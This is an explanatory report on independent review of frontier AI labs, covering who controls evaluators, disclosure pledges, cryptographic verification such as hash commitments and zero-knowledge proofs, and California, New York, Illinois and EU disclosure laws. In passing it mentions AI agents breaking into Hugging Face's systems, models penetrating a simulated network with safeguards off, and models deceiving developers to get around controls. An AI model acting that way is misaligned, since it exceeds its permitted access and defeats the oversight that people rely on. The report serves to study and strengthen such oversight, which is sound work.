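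The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks Congress should want to see the full assessment and everything else that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know and really think about the subject. Unlike Byrne's request, a subpoena would legally require the company to hand over evidence. It could also reach documents that METR never saw.

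Members of Congress would need expert help to understand evidence that puzzled METR and Anthropic's own researchers, and they might leak it or use it selectively. A subpoena could also discourage the openness that prompted it. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, was willing to accept them if the assessment couldn't have happened otherwise. If inviting a reviewer leads to a legal demand for everything she saw, other companies may not invite one. Congress could reduce that risk by demanding the same kinds of evidence from every frontier lab, including those that have never let a reviewer in.

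## Who controls the reviewers?

METR saw Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic doesn't have to invite it again. A company that lets a reviewer in usually chooses who she is, what she may look at and for how long. It may also pay her, have an employee watch her work, and ask to approve her report before anyone else reads it. Afterwards it decides whether she comes back. Because she knows the company has these powers, it can influence her through any of them without asking her to change her report.

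A company's power to choose its reviewers matters most when it can also suppress bad reviews. Suppose a model is dangerous, and any competent reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly calling it safe. If the company hires one reviewer who always publishes, the public gets false reassurance 20% of the time. If it can hire three and release only a favourable review, the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. If all three publish and readers believe the majority, the chance of false reassurance is about 10%. Adding reviewers can therefore help or hurt, depending on who controls publication, though these figures assume that the reviewers err independently.

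### What METR accepted in return for access

METR itself described some of these pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, asked each to approve the non-public information METR wanted to use, and then wrote the public report.

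The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. This was progress, because under some earlier agreements METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

But METR also let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether any other company dropped out or never took part. In Dye's model of disclosure, this kind of innocent explanation for silence allows a firm to hide bad news.

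Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and it did not flag those cuts.

METR said that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its conclusions. A reviewer that didn't need the companies' goodwill might also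 have dropped the weak claims, but it would have had less reason to avoid comparisons, which regulators and customers would find very useful.

### The September pledges

In June 2026, Amodei argued that the US government should require companies to test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 12 September, he committed Anthropic to a check that did not depend on government action. A team of outside evaluators would get continuing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

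Dario Amodei gave selective disclosure as one reason for independent review. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as noting that Anthropic's safety documents already run to hundreds of pages, but conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

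Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is helpful, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas the evaluators' access, which Nolan (2026) reported as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, depended only on Anthropic's promise. Gyges objected that METR, which Amodei had named as an example, was too small for the job and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also argued that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to meet accountants' standards of independence, because of their personal ties to Anthropic.

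Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, doubted that the industry should police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. This gives the company a reason to prefer reviewers who won't alarm investors, even if the offer is sincere.

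### The experts' conditions

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, published a letter setting out what would make the offer worth having. More than 100 experts signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They wanted evaluators inside every frontier lab, reviewing its models, its safeguards, how it trains and deploys its systems, and any incidents of real harm, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the main conditions:

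- Evaluators must be objective, transparent and independent, and the company must not be able to coerce them.
- They must have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- They must be able to go directly to the board and other governing bodies.
- They must be free to publish their results.
- The company must not retaliate against them.
- Each lab must bring in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

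Access to the board would let an evaluator bypass the managers whose work she is criticising. The ban on retaliation matters because a company can punish a critical reviewer by not renewing her contract. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who once led a team evaluating alignment at Anthropic, signed the letter and told Vennavally-Rao that companies should not be "grading their own homework". He added that evaluators must avoid political capture.

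These conditions cover what evaluators can see and publish, but not who should choose or pay them. The forum's members, including METR, would be obvious candidates for the work, so they have an interest in the outcome. But anyone who wanted a serious review would probably ask for similar conditions.

### A paid evaluator

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would lead the work. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

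Anthropic would pay for Faculty's work directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source of funding existed yet. Anthropic also acknowledged there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

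The fee is probably a smaller problem than the rest of Accenture's relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. By September 2026 no customer had a larger deployment of Claude Code than Accenture. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses trust Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt its sales.

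The choice has some merit. Accenture knows how businesses use these models, which a small research group may not, and it can hire enough people to answer Gyges' complaint about METR's size. It also isn't tied to one lab. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. But these partnerships give Accenture a commercial interest in both companies' reputations.

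Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet these criteria because it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it would still have a stake in Claude's success.

### The negotiations over publication

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, though the pledges had sounded as though evaluators could publish what they liked. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside the labs would take proprietary information to rivals. They were discussing having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one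 lab from working at another at the same time.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One of the two sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on. Stan mentions no similar change at OpenAI.

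Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with reviewers. It said reviewers it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts.

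In both replies, the companies concede that they have more control than the September promises suggested. According to its reply, Anthropic has more control over new reviewers than established ones, though the public has less reason to trust the new ones yet. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic can approve the reports of an evaluator it chose and pays. New reviewers may well misread a test, but the company could correct their mistakes without a veto. For METR's four-company report, for example, the companies could comment on the draft but not block it.

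The problem with OpenAI's rule is that a small cut can matter more than a large one. Anthropic's August risk report omitted the company's doubts about whether AI had doubled its research pace. Including them would have taken only a line or two, so a reviewer who could mention only large cuts could not have mentioned the omission.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working with company desks and equipment, and with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that it could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions fit the assessment METR published in November, since Anthropic had given up control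 of the conclusions but still controlled much of the evidence.

### Why the companies want some control

An embedded evaluator might see how a lab trains its next model months before rivals know it exists. She may later work for one of those rivals, or accidentally reveal something in a meeting with them. Anthropic usually redacts information because it could be misused or is commercially sensitive, and both reasons apply to such leaks too. A leak that helped a less careful company catch up could do harm as well as cost Anthropic money.

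Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a lab could reasonably worry about another attempt while METR held the lab's secrets.

Some restrictions on reviewers are reasonable. Stopping one person from working inside two labs at once does the public little harm. Applying the same rule to whole organisations would do much more, because there are few experienced evaluators and somebody has to be able to compare the labs. Having an employee observe the evaluators might stop them from copying files, but it would also discourage staff from speaking frankly. In 2025 Anthropic let METR contact its employees privately, which would be difficult if an observer were always present.

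The harder cases involve information that labs regard as crucial intellectual property but evaluators need to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model interests competitors, but it also helps a reviewer judge how big a jump in ability to expect. Rules about conduct can't settle whether secrecy or review matters more in such cases, and under the present agreements the company usually decides.

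### The UK institute's lost access

Government testers don't need a lab's money, but a lab can still decline to give them its models. The UK's AI Security Institute provided some of the best independent evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The refusal raised fears in Britain that the US government alone would review frontier models.

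It happened again within weeks when, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and called it standing policy for every new frontier model.

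The institute's exclusion was temporary. On 1 December it reported that, with their safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network. That month it also published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. This fits the official's account that American testers go first and allies follow.

A government may have good reasons to want the first look at a model that could attack its networks. But a delay matters when testing is meant to find problems before release, and the three September models were already on sale. The institute relied on the companies' cooperation, so it could not insist on seeing them earlier. It did not depend on the labs for money, but that did not protect it from a request by another government.

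The American alternative is hard for outsiders to assess. In the summer, the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only the participating companies would get the details, so a British reader who hears that American officials have tested a model can't find out what they tested it for. The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

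### Ways to loosen the company's hold

Each of the main proposals would take some of these powers away from the company and leave it others.

| Remedy | What the company would no longer control | What it could still do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The reviewer's pay | Choose her, limit her access and redact her report | Anthropic supported the idea, but had found no pool to pay into |
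| Assignment by a third party | Who reviews it, and whether she returns | Limit her access and redact her report | No such system for frontier labs |
| Fixed publication rights | Approval of her report | Choose her, pay her and limit her access | METR had part of this |
| Government testers | Their pay and usually who they are | Refuse or delay access if testing is voluntary | Testing in the US and UK depended on cooperation |

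A pooled fund would collect money from every frontier lab and pay evaluators regardless of their conclusions. Enough money is clearly available. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, which it could put into a common fund if one existed. Donations are another source, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But independently funded reviewers still need an invitation from the companies, as METR's account of its relations with them shows.

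Having an outside body assign the reviewer would deal with that more directly. If the company had to accept her, it could not shop around for a favourable opinion, and the chance of false reassurance in the earlier example would fall from 49% back to 20%. The company could be allowed to reject a limited number of candidates it did not trust with its secrets, much as lawyers may reject some jurors without giving a reason.

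The main difficulty is finding a reviewing body that the labs don't run. In September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the body that polices American stockbrokers. If the labs appointed the organisation's leaders and set its budget, they would still influence it indirectly. Elon Musk instead proposed that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals would certainly look hard for faults, but they are also the companies the labs most want to keep their secrets from.

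Labs could adopt fixed publication rights at once because they need no new institution. A contract could give the company a week or two to point out errors, list the kinds of detail it may remove, and let the evaluator report every removal and how much it affected her conclusions. It could also require both sides to announce if either ended the arrangement early. METR already has some of these rights at Anthropic. But a company could agree to all this and then let the contract lapse after one bad report, so publication rights work best together with assignment.

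Even a reviewer with all these protections could only report what she found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without supporting measures, such as agreed ways of measuring risk and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Companies can't credibly impose that duty on themselves. By November both labs supported some form of legislation. OpenAI had backed a House bill that would require embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included them in an outline for a federal law. Under a legal requirement, a lab could no longer end a review by withdrawing its invitation, though legislators would still have to decide who chooses the reviewer and what she may publish.

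## Can a claim be checked without publishing the dangerous part?

Even when a company gives a reviewer full access, the public has to trust the reviewer's account. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of that trust. Anthropic had been using one such technique, the hash commitment, for two months when Schneier complained in June 2026 that the company refused to release details of the flaws found through Glasswing and just said "trust us".

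### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of letters and digits, called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the document. A lab can therefore commit itself to a document without showing it to anyone:

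1. The lab writes the document *m*, such as a description of a software flaw.
2. It picks a long random number *r*.
3. It joins the two and computes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*).
4. It publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
5. When the danger has passed, it publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can recompute the hash, and if the result is *c*, this is the document the lab started with.

The random number *r* stops outsiders from finding the committed value by guessing. Suppose the lab commits to a whole-number test score from 0 to 100. Without *r*, an outsider could hash all 101 possible scores in a fraction of a second and see which matched. If *r* is 256 binary digits long, the outsider would have to try up to 2^256 values for each score, which no computer can do.

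The lab can't swap documents later unless it finds two with the same hash. For the 224-bit hashes that Anthropic used in April, finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts with the best known general method. If outsiders saw the hash on 7 April and the document matches it, the document existed by that date and nobody has altered it since.

However, the hashed document may be false or worthless. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote to their April post on Mythos Preview that the files behind their hashes could be empty. A lab could also publish hashes of two opposite predictions and later reveal only the correct one. Outsiders can notice this only if they can count the hashes whose documents the lab never revealed.

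### Anthropic's ledger

Carlini and colleagues published fifteen hashes for flaws and exploits they could not yet describe, including three flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. On 17 July the post still showed all fifteen hashes, but the documents were not necessarily overdue, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August.

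In May Anthropic started a much larger public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes by 2 November. Each hash covers a document that includes the flaw's location, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can download it and recompute the hash. Anthropic does not list a random number among the contents, but the omission probably matters little because nobody is likely to guess the exact wording of a technical report.

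Anthropic gives no total for the entries it has opened. The best outside counts come from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported 27 findings that maintainers had fixed and Anthropic had published, and ten others that were still closed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that by early September the ledger marked 202 of its 2,736 entries, or about 7%, as fixed. VulnCheck's November count of 217 was about 3% of the ledger. Fixed entries may not all be open, but these counts suggest that Anthropic was adding hashes much faster than it was opening them.

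The dates are also weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic says that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash or first listed it. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September. An outsider can rely only on the date a hash first appeared in public, and needs a saved copy of the page to prove it. Anthropic could easily fix this by sending each day's hashes to an independent archive.

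A reader who checks every open entry will also get too favourable an impression, because when Anthropic withdraws a finding before opening it, the public sees only the hash and the date. But Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so readers can at least count the withdrawals, which they could not do from a press release.

The hashed documents also record how severe Claude judged each flaw to be, so Anthropic can't quietly lower the ratings later to look better calibrated. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply their own rules that Claude can't see. The security firms it hired gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases.

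### Embargo deadlines

A commitment does not require a lab to open it by any particular date. Security researchers had a similar problem with software vendors. When a researcher reported a flaw privately, the vendor might leave it unfixed for months or years, since repairs cost money and customers did not know about the danger. Some researchers responded by publishing everything at once, which put pressure on vendors but exposed their customers. The compromise was a fixed deadline for publication, so that a vendor could not keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero chose 90 days in 2014.

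Anthropic sets such deadlines for the flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. From 1 January 2027, it will aim to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a fix is released, if sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress, and sets a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Once a fix is released, the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. It reserves the right to change the deadlines in "extenuating circumstances".

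Shorter deadlines make sense if others are likely to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 published entries for flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If maintainers can find a flaw independently, attackers can too, so secrecy protects users for less time than the lab might hope.

A lab could also set deadlines for releasing what it withholds, as Hugh Zhang asked OpenAI to do in 2019 and as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3. But such a deadline is weaker than one a researcher sets for a vendor, because the researcher can publish even if the vendor does nothing, while nobody else has the document to publish if a lab misses its own deadline.

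Cryptography can remove a lab's discretion over when to release a document. In a timelock scheme, several independent organisations jointly publish a new random value at regular intervals. A lab can encrypt a document so that only the value due on a chosen future date will unlock it, and then give out copies. On that date anyone can read the document, even if the lab no longer wants them to. But the lab also can't extend the deadline if a repair takes longer than expected, so the scheme suits embarrassing results better than dangerous ones.

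### Sealed computers

A commitment can preserve a lab's test results, but it can't show that the lab ran the test honestly. Some processors have a secure mode that encrypts a program's memory, so that in theory even the machine's owner can't see what the program is doing. The lab loads its weights and an auditor loads her questions. The processor runs the test, releases only the score, and signs a statement containing hashes of the program, the weights and the questions. The auditor never sees the weights, and the lab can't train on the questions because it never sees them.

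In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind and ran standard safety tests on a Llama 3.1 model. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that the secure mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

Outsiders still have to trust the chipmaker and the hardware. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from recent secure processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the lab usually owns in an audit, so it would be better to run the test in a neutral data centre. Someone must also check that the tested weights are the ones the lab offers to customers.

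### Zero-knowledge proofs

In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers would convince your friend that the colours differ, without revealing which colour each ball is.

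A language model computes its answers with arithmetic, so a lab can prove statements about that computation in a similar way. The lab first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then runs the model on a test, writes the whole calculation as a long list of equations, and uses them to produce a short proof that the committed weights give those answers to those questions. A 2024 paper by South, Camuto and colleagues, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed that developers publish benchmark scores with proofs of this kind.

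The outsider doesn't have to trust any chipmaker, but the lab has to do far more computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a full run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions would take up to about ten days. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per question, and the test would take more than two years. A lab could divide the work among many chips, and newer methods may be faster, but tests in which a model works alone for hours would need much more computing.

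Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that software has a flaw. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar and colleagues proved, without revealing the inputs, that they knew how to trigger well-known flaws in old versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic might have supported some of its April claims this way. But the program has to be named in the proof, so attackers would learn where to look.

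As with ordinary testing, it is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. A lab can prove that its model failed every question on a test of dangerous skills, but not that the model would still have failed with a better prompt.

### Which model answered?

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could use hidden changes, like those Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5, to alter answers for one demographic group, political party or person, and that anyone else would find this very hard to discover. Forethought wants companies to promise not to use such undisclosed interventions, and expects outside verification to replace these promises eventually.

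Outsiders can already test for substitution if they have the original weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the services gave a measurably different pattern of answers. Outsiders can't run this test on Fable because only Anthropic has its weights.

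A reviewer inside the company could check a claim without publishing the dangerous part. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) describes a method in which the server attaches a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to each answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the weights repeats the calculation, which takes less time than generating the answer, and compares fingerprints. In their experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

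The reviewer could check a random sample instead of every answer. If the company altered 0.03% of all answers, as Anthropic expected to do with Fable, rechecking 10,000 would give her about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer. To protect privacy, she could run the comparison on a sealed computer and see only the mismatches. But if the company altered only one person's answers, a random sample would almost certainly miss them. That person would need each answer to come with a signed statement from secure hardware, covering the weights, the prompt and any filters.

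### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

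The two messages are compatible. Replacing encryption takes years, so an operator may need to hurry even if nobody can attack yet. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) nevertheless presented them as a disagreement. The public couldn't tell how urgent the work was, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They restricted access to the findings and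 promised stronger safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed part of this two days earlier. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. His statement is better evidence than the companies' statements because his agency doesn't sell AI models. However, the agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, so it was not an entirely independent source.

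Without the details, cryptographers could comment more on the policy than on the mathematics. Goldwasser wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cited this argument to defend testing their models for such abilities, and it also suggests that secrecy will protect people only for a while. Some of the earlier alarm came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some would break systems in use. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that many of the rumours misread this prediction and that talk of "cracked" encryption went too far.

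The companies' conduct gives some support to the safety reason they offer for withholding details. Anthropic withheld details when people might be at risk, but in July it had openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Both companies have also brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can partly check this, since anyone who connects to a company's website can see which kind of encryption it offers.

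The companies could have included a hash of the findings in their statement, but they didn't. A hash would not have helped attackers, and it would later have let people check that the companies had the result they claimed in December and not a more impressive one from the following spring.

Proving that the weaknesses are real would be harder now. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a July post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that a complete, fast attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A lab could even keep the code secret and demonstrate the attack by solving puzzles that outsiders set. But this would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it would not work for a discovery that makes an attack faster but still too slow to carry out. For such discoveries, the post recommends computer-checked proofs, but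 warns that human experts often still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. If the December findings are of this kind, outsiders will need trusted reviewers as well as computer-checked proofs.

### What proof can settle

These tools address the objection about checking better than they address the other two. They can establish that a document existed by a certain date, that a model got a certain score, or that a particular system wrote an answer. They help much less with claims that a model is safe. They also don't help much with accounts of past incidents, because a lab can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one.

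Checking a claim without publishing the dangerous part hardly affects the concentration of knowledge. A university that receives perfect proof that a lab has a better training method still can't use the method. That changes only when a deadline for releasing the method expires.

A deadline that someone else can enforce also stops the lab from deciding how long to stay silent. Proving a claim can't settle the remaining decisions about danger. Even if the companies had proved in December that the weaknesses were real, a hospital choosing which systems to replace first would still have wanted to know which algorithms were affected. The companies and the US government decided to withhold that information for now.

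## What must companies disclose by law, and what may they redact?

No American law required frontier labs to report publicly on the catastrophic risks of their models until California's took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has had its own rules since August 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that companies should publish the frameworks they use to manage these risks. None of these laws requires a company to publish its weights, training methods or research.

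### The four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

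These duties apply even if a company gives a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. They don't apply if the company shares the model mainly for testing or keeps it in-house. For models used internally, the company sends risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request.

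New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also brought the act close to California's law, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add publication requirements by regulation, which California's emergency office cannot do.

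Illinois added yearly audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting by companies to independent verification. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee, the delay was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

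The EU's AI Act relies more on scrutiny by officials. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

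| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | Outside checks | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at release | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | None required | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | None required | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
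| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same as New York | Yearly audit by a firm the company chooses | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed | Full safety frameworks and model reports; serious incidents | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; Commission testing | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

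For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while the fine for a first violation in any of the three states is at most $1 million. A company that size could treat the state fine as a business expense, though it might still fear bad press.

The state laws also define incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's reporting duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. SB 53 mostly counts events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. So the public had to rely on an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. Three researchers spent six days at its offices on seven questions settled in advance, and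 OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A federal draft from June 2026 would have covered incidents in which nobody was hurt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out deception.

### The redaction clauses

The three state laws have almost identical redaction clauses. A company may remove what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

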